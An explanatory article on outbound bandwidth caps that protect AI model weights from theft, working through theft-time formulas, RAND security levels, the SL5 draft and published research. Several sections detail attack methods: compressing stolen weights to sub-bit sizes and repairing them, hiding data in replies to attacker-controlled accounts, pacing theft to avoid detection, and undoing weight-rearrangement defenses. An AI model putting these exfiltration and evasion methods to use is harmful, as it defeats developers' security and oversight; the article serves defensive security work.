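# Limiting outbound data from servers that hold AI model weights: how the caps work and what they cost

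## What an outbound cap is and where the idea came from

An outbound cap is an enforced limit on how much data may leave a defined group of computers. AI developers have begun to use such caps to protect their models from theft. A large model's file is far bigger than the text the model sends to users, so a cap that leaves room for the text can make copying the file out over the network very slow. Security engineers also call this egress limiting or upload limiting. They set the cap as a rate (bits per second), a volume (bytes per day) or both, and count the traffic that crosses a boundary around the machines that hold the model.

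### Weights, inference and the open connection

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they account for most of what a developer has to lose. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, called inference, is far cheaper. RAND estimated that it cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes; four tokens make about three English words. A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids the cost of training. The thief still has to find computers to run the model on and work out its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The developer's restrictions and monitoring don't apply to the stolen copy.

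When someone uses an AI model, their request enters the data center as inbound traffic and the model's reply leaves as outbound traffic, or egress. Only outbound traffic can carry stolen weights, so an outbound cap doesn't limit inbound traffic. Long documents that users submit and software that engineers load onto the servers don't count toward the cap.

Disconnecting a server from the outside would prevent leaks over the network, but it would also stop the server from answering customers. RAND assumes that commercial models must be constantly available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that inference providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centers. Firewalls and passwords help keep intruders off the servers,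 but an intruder who controls a server can send stolen data out inside its permitted replies to users. An outbound cap limits how much data can leave even when the attacker has beaten every other defense.

### One division

The arithmetic of the defense fits on a line:

minimum theft time = size of the weights ÷ permitted outbound rate

The minimum theft time is the shortest time in which a complete, usable copy of the weights could cross the boundary. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes, of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. Based on those estimates, a reference site has a 1 TB weight file and sends its users 1 TB of text a day. The cap must allow that traffic, so the lowest workable cap is 1 TB a day, which makes the minimum theft time one day. Without a cap, the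 file would cross a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds.

Rinberg says both numbers are rough. One reader of the post used published token counts and model sizes to estimate 1 to 10 TB for the weights and 1 to 10 TB a day for each data center's output. The result depends only on the ratio of the two, so a 10 TB model at a site that produces 10 TB of text a day also gives one day.

Demand varies over the day. Suppose the reference site sends data at three times its average rate for four hours a day and at 0.6 times the average for the other twenty, which still adds up to 1 TB. The average is then about 93 megabits per second and the peak about 278. Under a cap on daily volume, a thief would need one day to copy the weights. A cap on speed alone would have to allow the peak rate, and a thief who used that rate continuously would finish in eight hours.

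The formula also assumes that the thief uses all the permitted traffic to carry weights. Another reader of Rinberg's post doubted this, since someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, and replied that an attacker who can use only a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long. The pessimistic figure is still worth keeping because it doesn't require guessing how skilled the attacker is. A channel that can carry at most 100 gigabytes (GB) a day has that limit no matter who controls the computers behind it. Rinberg thinks the limit could be enforced with under 200 lines of code, or simply by a wire with limited bandwidth.

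An outbound cap is useful only when the data being stolen is large. Rinberg gives a second example with a low-rank adapter, a small add-on file that specializes an existing model. At a site that sends out 1 GB a day, stealing a 100 MB adapter would take at least 2.4 hours. A limit on bytes can't protect the techniques behind a model, which take even less data to convey. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these techniques, unlike the model's weights, do not exist as one digital object, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away.

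### What a day is worth

Whether a delay helps depends on what the defenders can do with it. Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by speed. A fast theft ends before any human can step in. In their example, an attacker who has broken into 10,000 servers sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes seconds to send on an uncapped network. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, long enough for an incident-response team to notice it, trace it and cut it off. A slow theft takes months or years, and by then the model may have lost its value because better ones have replaced it.

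According to Rinberg's later post, the cap turns a fast theft into an intermediate one, and monitoring turns that into a slow one, because a thief who wants to stay unnoticed has to take less at a time. The 10,000-server attack shows why the cap has to limit the combined traffic crossing the boundary, so that splitting the file among servers doesn't help the attacker. If each server had its own limit instead, the attacker could get the file out faster by using many servers at once.

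The reference site's time of one day is at the short end of the intermediate range. One day is enough for a team that is on duty, trusts its alarms and has the authority to shut the system down, but not for a team that doesn't learn of the problem until after the weekend.

How long a cap must delay theft depends on what the developer fears the thief will do with the model. Rinberg gives two years as an example of a period after which newer models would be meaningfully different. That delay seems long enough if the thief is a competitor who wants a commercial product. But slow theft can still be harmful if the thief wants the model to help build a weapon, because a two-year-old copy would be as capable as it ever was, even if better models existed elsewhere.

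### Greenblatt's proposal

The idea has no clear inventor. Ryan Greenblatt made the first detailed public case for it in February 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. He wrote that the ideas were not especially original and that the general proposal was probably already well known. The post starts from the point that model weights are large and take longer to send out than the things security teams usually guard, such as source code or the emails of dissidents, which are small enough for an intruder to take in moments.

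Greenblatt asked whether a developer could limit the total uploads from its inference servers so tightly that an attacker in full control of them could never get the weights out, while customers noticed no difference. That depends on how much text a model produces over its working life. Greenblatt concluded that for a lab's most powerful model, the total would probably be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself, and suggested ways to close the gap, mainly by compressing replies before they leave the servers. The reference site fits that estimate. It sends out 365 times the size of its weights in a year, so its output would have to shrink several hundredfold before such a limit could work there.

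Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25% chance that the proposal could, at fairly low cost, ensure that attackers cannot extract the weights without getting past the data center's physical security, for instance by walking out with a thumb drive. The estimate was higher, about 60%, that serious effort on compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. Greenblatt disclaimed expertise in security, had spent some 30 to 50 hours thinking about the topic, and had not had specialists review the post.

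Greenblatt's post also describes attacks that a cap may not prevent. An intruder who cannot remove the model might run it on the developer's own hardware for unmonitored work. An intruder might also compress the weights before sending them out, or train a smaller imitation inside the data center and steal that, though Greenblatt thought the training would be hard to hide. Physical theft also remains possible, but Greenblatt considered forcing attackers to resort to it a big win.

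Much of the appeal of an outbound cap is that it requires trusting so little hardware and software. In the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, one reader proposed isolating the weights with virtual machines, software partitions that keep programs out of each other's memory. The reply was that isolation is also worth having, but a bandwidth limit can run on a simple processor, without the complexity of modern chips and operating systems, so the case that it works can be stronger.

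### RAND's numbers

The post cited earlier RAND work on securing weights, and RAND's final report followed in mid-2024. That report defines five security levels. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The top three levels all include output limits, but the limits cover different things at each level.

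At SL3, an output limit is one of several options for staff who work with the weights. Researchers may run any code on a secured server as long as its total output stays very low, for example under 1% of the size of the weights per year. SL4 extends the limit to every network connection between the weights and the outside world and requires hardware to enforce it, such as cables with limited bandwidth. RAND gives 5% of the weights per year as an example, but says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. At SL5, one of two ways to store the weights is on a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 GB a month may leave in any form, including hard drives and paper documents.

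| RAND level | What the limit covers | Limit | Minimum theft time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 (one option) | Output of researchers' code | Under 1% of the weights a year (example) | Over 100 years |
| SL4 | All network connections | 5% of the weights a year (example) | 20 years |
| SL5 (one option) | Everything leaving an isolated network | 50 GB a month | 20 months |

The last column, calculated by simple division, shows that the figures do not form a steady progression. For a 1 TB model, the SL5 allowance is twelve times the SL4 one. The levels are cumulative, so the stricter network limit would still apply at SL5, and the 50 GB also covers physical media that several people must approve. Still, nobody appears to have derived these numbers from a common target. The SL3 example is similarly loose. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month, with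 perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove 1 TB, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, and would be moving data at sixty times the 1% that RAND gives as its example for the total. RAND also equates an output limit of 400 kilobytes an hour with about 100 bits per second, when it is about 100 bytes per second.

The SL4 figure matters most for a company with customers because it covers the connection that serves them. Five percent of 1 TB is 50 GB a year, and the reference site sends 365 TB a year, 7,300 times as much. A developer with that traffic could not meet RAND's example limit through small cuts in traffic. It would have to change what data it sends out or serve the public some other way. For SL5, RAND expects production models to run inside sealed, tamper-proof modules that can answer queries but cannot output the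 weights. RAND knew of no existing device of that kind.

RAND's report describes a "heated debate" over output limits among the experts it interviewed. Some thought that limits are extremely useful and that legitimate users would hardly notice them. Others thought that limits do not work and cannot be imposed without severely harming legitimate use. RAND does not resolve the disagreement, which may arise partly because people are picturing different systems. A very tight limit is practical for a research server that returns a few charts a day, but not for a public chatbot.

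### From proposal to practice

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had added "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of ASL-3, its security standard against sophisticated non-state attackers. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

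A stricter version appeared in March 2026, when Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned RAND's top security level, SL5, into a list of requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their organization, the SL5 Task Force, is a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025. Its participants include decision-makers from AI labs, national security leaders, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The standard is a nonbinding preliminary draft, version 0.1. It concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that labs could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to. It is written as a supplement to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security controls.

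The draft places the weights and every system that needs direct access to them in a weight enclave, an isolated zone inside a larger network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to enforce the cap at the edge of the enclave, and the cap must prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". They also call for monitoring. Any data too large to send under the cap must be moved on encrypted physical media.

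A tight cap is much easier to impose on the SL5 network than on a public service, because the network has no public users. The draft assumes a lab whose models do most of their valuable work internally, on automated AI research, and send their output only to the lab's staff and other computers. The cap requirement applies only where the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they are not, the lab needs other controls. The draft says that limits should reflect the size of the model and the threat, but it lists the specific thresholds among its open questions.

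### Making theft visible, or making it infeasible

These sources recommend caps for two different purposes. One is to make theft visible, by forcing a thief either to use so much of the permitted traffic that someone notices or to go slowly. The other is to make theft infeasible, so that even an undetected thief cannot finish in a useful time. Rinberg describes the cap as buying time for detection and response, which is the first purpose. The SL5 draft's requirement serves the second, and Greenblatt's 25% was for a guarantee of the second kind. Anthropic's announcement leans toward the first. It describes blocking suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use reveals a possible theft, and its longer-term goal of making theft very difficult before detection still relies on detection happening.

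At the reference site, a cap of 1 TB a day serves the first purpose reasonably well, because a thief in a hurry would have to displace all customer traffic for a day, and the complaints would reveal the theft. The same cap does almost nothing against a patient thief. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined a leak of 128 bytes, about one ordinary sentence of text, in each user session. At 10 million sessions a month, stealing a 0.64 TB model would take 550 months, and at a billion sessions a month it would take five and a half. The faster leak comes to 128 GB a month, about 0.4% of what the reference site sends out, so a cap at the level of normal traffic would not stop it. Catching it would require a way to find stolen data inside ordinary replies.

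To rule out a thief who copies the weights out slowly, using the cap alone, the reference site would first have to decide how long the theft must take. If it chose two years, it would have to lower the cap to about 1.4 GB a day, about 1/730 of what its customers now receive.

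## Calculating how long theft would take at a given cap

A cap of 1.4 GB a day protects a 1 TB file for two years only if the thief must take every byte the developer stores and can use every byte the cap permits. In practice a thief can shrink the weights before sending them, which shortens the theft. Few thieves could fill all of a site's outbound traffic with stolen data, which lengthens it. A fuller formula has a term for each effect:

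theft time in days = (number of parameters × bits per parameter) ÷ (permitted outbound bits per day × usable share)

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Bits per parameter refers to the smallest copy the thief would accept, which may store each parameter in far fewer bits than the developer's own file does. The usable share is the fraction of permitted traffic that the thief can use to carry stolen data. With a usable share of 1, the formula gives the minimum theft time.

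### Size in bits per parameter

Developers usually start with 16 bits per parameter, and many round to 8 or 4 bits to save memory when they serve the model, which is known as quantization. A model with a trillion parameters therefore takes up 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits or 500 GB at 4 bits. In the comments on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a reader started from Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which gives 3 TB at 8 bits and 1.5 TB at 4 bits. The calculations below assume that the reference site's 1 TB file holds a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) also gives a count of a trillion parameters for the open model Kimi K2.

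A model file's labeled bit width can understate its size. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, found that one publisher's "2-bit" versions of a small model store 2.82 to 3.62 bits per parameter, because they keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision. Compression ratios can also mislead, since they depend on the starting size. Compressing to 1 bit per parameter shrinks a 16-bit file sixteenfold, but the reference site's 8-bit file only eightfold.

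Weights are generally harder to compress than text, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes. Rinberg and colleagues simplify their proofs by modeling the weights as a random string, which no method can compress. This assumption is reasonable for an exact copy, but a thief could use an inexact one.

### Several sites and the usable share

If a developer runs the same model at several data centers and a thief controls machines in all of them, the thief can take a different part of the file from each site, so the permitted rates add up. Ten sites with caps of 1 TB a day allow 10 TB a day in total, enough to remove a 1 TB file in 2.4 hours. To restore the one-day minimum, the developer would have to limit each site to 100 GB a day. No single device monitors all ten streams, so the developer must divide the total in advance and lower every site's allowance when a new site opens. The same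 applies to the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which allows several weight enclaves at different facilities, with a bandwidth limit at the boundary of each.

The usable share is harder to estimate. Greenblatt argued in a Redwood Research post that it would probably be small, because an attacker would struggle to keep up a huge volume of fake requests for long, and hiding data in real users' replies tends to make the replies worse, which users may notice. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues on a 30-billion-parameter model, checking replies against what the model should have produced cut the usable share below 0.5%. For a 1 TB model at a site that sends out 1 TB a day, that would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200. This assumes the thief cannot compress the weights. Compressing them to a sixteenth of their size would reduce 200 days to 12.5.

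### A worked case

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, combined these terms in a model of one particular theft. The attacker has already broken into an inference server and can read the weights, but cannot walk out with a drive. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the attacker has to hide the data inside ordinary-looking replies to accounts that the attacker controls. The time needed, in days, is

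T = M·c ÷ (E·N·s)

and the chance of finishing before the developer notices is (1 − p)^T.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the weights before compression | 2.88 × 10¹³ bits (3.6 TB) |
| c | Compressed size divided by original size | 1/32 |
| E | Bits sent to each account per day | 240,000 for text |
| N | Accounts the attacker uses each day | 200,000 |
| s | Share of the bits in a reply that can carry hidden data | 0.1 |
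| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.001 |

The case is loosely based on GPT-4. M corresponds to 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so c leaves half a bit per parameter. E is ten pages of text a day, at 500 words a page and six characters a word. N is based on an assumed 100 million daily users and a guess that an attacker could control at most 0.2% of them before the accounts became easy to spot. The value of s comes from a published method that hides up to 5 bits in each word, and an average word takes about 40 bits to store.

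After compression, the thief has to move 9 × 10¹¹ bits, or 112.5 GB. The accounts can carry 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10⁹ bits a day, or 600 MB. The theft takes about 188 days and has an 83% chance of success. Without compression, it would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and the chance of success would be about 0.2%.

The authors also considered services that send out more than text. The next table applies their formula to each kind of service.

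| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed: time and chance of success | Compressed: time and chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
| Also one image | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, 99.6% |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days, 99.4% | 4.5 hours, over 99.9% |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours, over 99.9% | 7 minutes, over 99.9% |

A single image a day speeds up the theft by a factor of 51, more than the thirty-two-fold compression does. An outbound cap that leaves room for video gives the weights almost no protection. The developer can avoid this by separating the servers that hold the language model from the machines that assemble the final output, as Brown and colleagues suggest. Then only the language model's own output has to cross the boundary, and the first row of the table applies.

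The formula doesn't include a cap, but its inputs imply a minimum. A hundred million users receiving 240,000 bits each add up to 3 TB a day, so the cap must be at least that high. The thief takes 600 MB a day, or 0.02% of that amount. If the thief could use all 3 TB, stealing the compressed weights would take 54 minutes. The 188-day estimate therefore holds only if the attacker has at most 200,000 accounts and hides at most a tenth of a bit in each bit of text. A cap at the level of normal traffic would not slow this thief, but a developer could reduce E by making replies smaller and lowering the cap to match.

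The chance of success is very sensitive to p, the daily chance of detection, which the authors call "highly situational". At their value of 0.1%, the developer would take a thousand days, on average, to notice an attacker who has broken into the servers and is using 200,000 accounts. At 1%, the 188-day theft would succeed only 15% of the time.

Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that they keep p the same however fast the data leaves. Under that assumption, a thief should always go as fast as possible, because going faster shortens the theft without raising the daily risk of detection. If the daily risk instead rises in proportion to speed, halving the speed halves the risk each day but doubles the number of days, so the overall chance of success stays roughly the same. That chance then depends only on the total amount of data, which the thief can still reduce through compression. If the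 risk rises more steeply than the speed, the thief does best by going slowly, perhaps so slowly that the cap has no effect.

### How far the weights can shrink

Engineers usually compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the model has to run quickly in its compressed form. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training, for far less than training a model from scratch would cost. In an earlier account of the work, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika reported that this freedom allowed up to sixteenfold compression with little loss. The 2026 paper gives results for two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen2-7B (7 billion). The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%.

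| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | about 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed fourteenfold, to 1.15 bits per parameter (the paper calls this sixteenfold). At 0.58 bits, the setting closest to the half bit in the worked case, it lost 8.1 points. That is about a quarter of its lead over a model that started from random weights and received the same repair training. Repair training alone therefore doesn't explain the scores, and the compressed weights still held most of what the test measures.

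The larger model did much worse. At about 1.5 bits it lost 22 points and ended up below the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which takes up a sixth of the space, so a thief would have done better to steal the smaller one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the larger model was repaired with 50 million tokens of training text and the smaller one with a billion. More training might have closed some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a stolen copy should count as usable only if it is better than the models the thief could get without stealing anything.

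MMLU scores may also understate the damage. At 1.15 bits, the smaller model gave the correct next token in ordinary web text about a third less probability, on average, than the original did. Multiple-choice tests can miss such losses. Sukthanker and Cameron made several 2-bit versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, leaving out different steps of their method. Average scores on seven standard question-answering tests stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, while accuracy on MATH-500, a set of multi-step mathematics problems, fell from 43 to as low as 28.

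Sukthanker and Cameron used the full method to compress a larger model, with 14 billion parameters, from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. Its reasoning held up well, scoring 94.8 on MATH-500 against 97.5 for the original. This version runs without being decompressed, so a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could probably compress it further.

Frontier models are far larger than any of these. Kimi K2, for example, has more than 140 times as many parameters as Qwen2-7B. Brown and colleagues think that larger models may be easier to compress, and the upper end of their headline range, "16× to 100×", depends on this being true. Their main evidence is that the weights of Llama-3-70B stayed very close to the originals when compressed to as little as 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold reduction. But they measured only the error in the weights. They lacked the resources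 to run full evaluations on the Llama 3 models, and a small average error doesn't guarantee that a model still works.

Other evidence that larger models withstand compression better is weak. In *Learning Grouped Lattice Vector Quantizers for Low-Bit LLM Compression* (2025), the largest Llama-2 model predicted text best at 1 bit per parameter, but larger models also predict better before compression. In *BitShare* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026), a common 2-bit method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, 6.4-fold in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and 9.9-fold in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The two models come from different families, so something other than size may explain the difference. Ren and colleagues did no repair training, so their figures apply to a thief who would not take the time to do it.

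The accuracy a model loses to compression also depends on its architecture. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (2025) found that uniform 2-bit compression cut the average accuracy of one such model, Mixtral-8×22B, from 72.6% to 37.1%. Restoring precision to only a few of the experts recovered much of the lost accuracy in the Mixtral models, but less in a model from DeepSeek.

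A defender can assume that a thief could compress the weights to 4 bits per parameter with almost no loss of quality, since Ren and colleagues describe common formats as close to lossless at that level. The 14-billion-parameter result suggests that 2 bits is realistic for a skilled thief. Half a bit is a cautious assumption that nobody has shown to hold for a large model, and 0.1 bits is speculation. At the reference site's cap of 1 TB a day, these assumptions give the following times.

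| Bits per parameter | Size of the copy | Thief uses all traffic | Thief uses 10% | Thief uses 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (as stored) | 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days | 200 days |
| 4 | 500 GB | 12 hours | 5 days | 100 days |
| 2 | 250 GB | 6 hours | 2.5 days | 50 days |
| 0.5 | 62.5 GB | 90 minutes | 15 hours | 12.5 days |

The attacker would also have to compress the weights on the compromised servers, which would take computing power and storage and might expose the theft. Brown and colleagues leave this work out of their model, but they think an attacker could reduce the risk of detection by compressing the weights in small pieces.

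### Making the weights harder to steal

A developer might slow the thief by training the weights to resist compression. Brown and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Compression exploits patterns in the weights, so they trained the model on 100 million more tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of each weight matrix. The compressed weights then needed 3 to 10% more bits for the same accuracy. In the worked case, that would extend the theft from 188 days to between 193 and 206, a small gain compared with the more than 5,800 days that compression cuts from the theft.

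Rearranging the weights looked more promising. Greenblatt pointed out in his post that the order of the neurons in a model is arbitrary. Shuffling them consistently leaves the model's behavior unchanged and takes very little time. If the developer reshuffles often, pieces the thief copied on different days won't fit together. The thief must then send more data or put each piece into a standard order first, which might be hard to do unnoticed.

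Brown and colleagues tested a version of this idea that they credit to Buck Shlegeris. It applies to attention, the part of a language model that computes how strongly each word bears on the others. Attention uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, but the scores depend only on their product, W_QᵀW_K. The developer can therefore pick any invertible matrix O, multiply W_K by it and cancel the effect in W_Q:

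(O⁻ᵀW_Q)ᵀ(O·W_K) = W_QᵀO⁻¹O·W_K = W_QᵀW_K

Both matrices now look different, and the model works exactly as before. But their product never changes, so an attacker can use it as a fixed reference to align pieces from different days. The authors confirmed that they could recover one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B this way with only tens of steps of extra training. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so they have not shown that an attacker could undo the defense for a whole model with little compute. Adding noise to the weights made recovery less accurate but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and the authors expect a sophisticated attacker to filter out the noise.

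Rearrangement also fails against an attacker who can store one complete compressed copy of the weights inside the boundary, because the attacker can keep sending that copy however often the developer rearranges the live weights. To prevent this, the developer would have to wipe the servers' memory at each change, as the tested scheme does, and watch for unexplained files of that size. Until someone finds a transformation that is hard to reverse, a developer choosing a cap should not count on rearrangement to lengthen the theft.

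Brown and colleagues preferred a watermark to the other defenses they tried. A watermark is a hidden signature in the weights that identifies where and when a copy originated. It requires few resources, and it survived ordinary further training in their tests. It helps to trace a stolen model but does not slow the theft.

### From a required delay to a cap

A developer who knows how long a theft must take can turn the formula around:

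permitted outbound volume per day = size of the smallest usable copy ÷ (required delay × usable share)

If the cap is meant to give defenders time to act, the theft must take at least as long as they need to notice it, investigate it and cut the connection. Suppose the reference site's team can count on an alarm within five days and needs two more to respond, for a total of seven days. For a 2-bit copy of 250 GB and a thief who uses all the permitted traffic, the cap comes to about 36 GB a day, one twenty-eighth of what the site sends its users. If the developer is confident that a thief could use no more than a tenth of the traffic, the cap can rise to 357 GB a day.

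Few teams can promise an alarm by a fixed date. If detection is a matter of chance, with probability p each day, and the developer will accept a probability q that the theft succeeds, then

required delay = response time + ln q ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 1% chance of success, the second term is about 4,600 days when p is 0.1%, the value Brown and colleagues use. It drops to 458 days when p is 1% and 44 days when p is 10%. Raising the daily chance of detection from 1% to 10% therefore lets the developer set a cap about ten times higher, as long as the response time is short. For a site that cannot reduce its traffic much further, better monitoring may be the cheaper way to reach the same level of safety. However, p is hard to estimate because it has to be the chance of catching an attacker who is trying to avoid detection, and past alarms are weak evidence of that.

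To make theft infeasible even if nobody notices it, the cap must delay the thief for the model's useful life. The next table gives the cap needed for several delays at the reference site, assuming the thief can use all the permitted traffic.

| Required delay | Copy as stored (1 TB) | 2-bit copy (250 GB) | Half-bit copy (62.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 TB a day | 250 GB a day | 62.5 GB a day |
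| 1 week | 143 GB a day | 36 GB a day | 8.9 GB a day |
| 30 days | 33 GB a day | 8.3 GB a day | 2.1 GB a day |
| 2 years | 1.4 GB a day | 340 MB a day | 86 MB a day |

Allowing for compression reduces the two-year cap from 1.4 GB a day to as little as 86 MB, or about one kilobyte per second for an entire data center, which is too little to run a public service. If checks on replies hold the usable share to 0.5%, every cap in the table can be 200 times higher, and a cap of about 17 GB a day would protect the half-bit copy for two years.

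That larger allowance gives a weaker guarantee, because it fails if the attacker gets around the checks. The figures in the table hold whatever the attacker does to the servers, provided the cap works and the estimate of the smallest usable copy is right. A developer can use both calculations for a single cap. At 36 GB a day, a thief would need a week to steal the 2-bit copy by taking over all the traffic, which would disrupt the service the whole time, or nearly four years if limited to 0.5% of it.

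The SL5 draft gives no such number. Thiergart and colleagues ask only that its limits make theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales". No later proposal appears to have set a threshold, so RAND's 2024 examples seem to be the only published figures.

Compression considerably shortens the theft times in those examples. Under RAND's SL5 option of 50 GB a month, stealing a 1 TB file would take 20 months, but stealing a 2-bit copy would take five months and a half-bit copy about five and a half weeks. Under the SL4 example of 5% of the weights a year, the full file would take 20 years and the half-bit copy 15 months. A limit set as a percentage of the stored file will therefore protect less as compression improves. A developer can avoid this by setting the limit as a minimum time for stealing the smallest usable copy, but then has to lower the cap whenever someone publishes a better way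 to compress models.

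## Measuring the outbound traffic that serving users needs

A tighter cap always slows a thief, but a cap set below the traffic that users need will delay or drop their replies. AI companies usually report their volume in tokens rather than network traffic, and most published counts combine models' input with their output. Only the output has to leave the servers, and sending it creates more traffic than its length suggests.

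### From tokens to bytes

A language model's raw output is a series of tokens, each a number that identifies one entry in a fixed vocabulary. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 entries, so 2 bytes per token is a common round figure, though it is slightly low for models with vocabularies of 100,000 or 200,000 entries, which need 17 or 18 bits per token. English sent as plain text takes about 4 bytes per token, because a token averages about four characters of one byte each. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, and most Chinese characters take three.

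If the reference site's 1 TB a day is plain text, it amounts to 250 billion tokens. Sending the same tokens as numeric IDs would take about 500 GB, so a traffic estimate can be off by a factor of two even if the token count is right.

Streaming can add far more. Chat services usually show a reply as the model writes it, so they send many small messages. Each message carries addressing headers, extra bytes for encryption, and formatting such as field names and an ID. The next table assumes 200 bytes of formatting per message. The figures for headers and encryption are typical minimums for an encrypted internet connection.

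| Bytes per message | 1 token | 10 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Formatting | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Encryption | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Network headers | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Total | 284 | 320 | 1,480 |
| Traffic for 1 TB of text | 71 TB | 8 TB | 1.2 TB |

With one token per message, the site would send 71 bytes for every byte of text. A cap high enough to allow that would let an attacker copy the 1 TB file in about 20 minutes. The developer could leave the overhead out of the count, but an attacker who controls the servers can put stolen data in the formatting as easily as in the text. Greenblatt thought overhead would be acceptable if attackers couldn't use it to carry data, but expected that to be harder to ensure than counting every bit sent.

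Most of the overhead doesn't need to cross the boundary. A machine outside can hold the user's connection and add the formatting, while the servers inside send only tokens. Greenblatt suggested grouping conversations, so one message might carry ten tokens for each of 128 users under a single short ID. At 2 bytes per token, that is 2,560 bytes of content in two network packets, plus about 140 bytes of overhead, or 2.1 bytes per token in total. Users would see their text arrive ten tokens at a time.

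### What has to leave

The servers have to send out a model's final answers and most of its tool calls, which are short instructions for another program to search the web, open a file or run code. If that program runs inside the boundary, the call can stay there, but any web request the program makes still goes out. Prompts and the results of tools that run elsewhere are inbound traffic. Reasoning tokens often don't need to be sent out.

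Audio and images take up much more data than text. A minute of speech contains about 200 tokens, which is 800 bytes as text but 240 KB as audio at 32 kilobits per second. A 1 MB image is as large as 250,000 tokens of plain text. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that people had made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana models. Even spread over a full year, that is 137 million images a day, or 137 TB a day at an assumed 1 MB each.

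Keeping this traffic outside the language model's boundary, as Brown and colleagues suggest, is easy only if a separate model makes the pictures, which may become less common. Pichai also announced Gemini Omni, a model designed to produce any type of output from any type of input, beginning with video. To tightly cap such a model's outbound data, its developer would have to send the output across the boundary in a compact form and turn it into video outside.

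### Agents that run for hours

Token totals become a worse guide to outbound traffic as agents spread. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. Suppose a coding agent takes 200 steps, and at each one it writes 300 tokens and gets back a 1,000-token result. It writes 60,000 tokens in all, or 240 KB of plain text. Because the model needs the whole history at every step, it processes about 26 million tokens by the end, and output is 0.2% of that total. If the provider counts each tool result only once, output is 23% of the total for the same work.

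Agents also raise each person's usage, because they can keep working while nobody reads their output. Rinberg asked roughly 20 colleagues in AI safety about their use and estimated that their model calls and agents produce 5 GB of outbound traffic a week, with about 20 times as much inbound. If the estimate covers all 20 people, each accounts for about 36 MB of outbound traffic a day. That is more than a thousand times the ten pages of text a day that Brown and colleagues assumed for a chatbot user.

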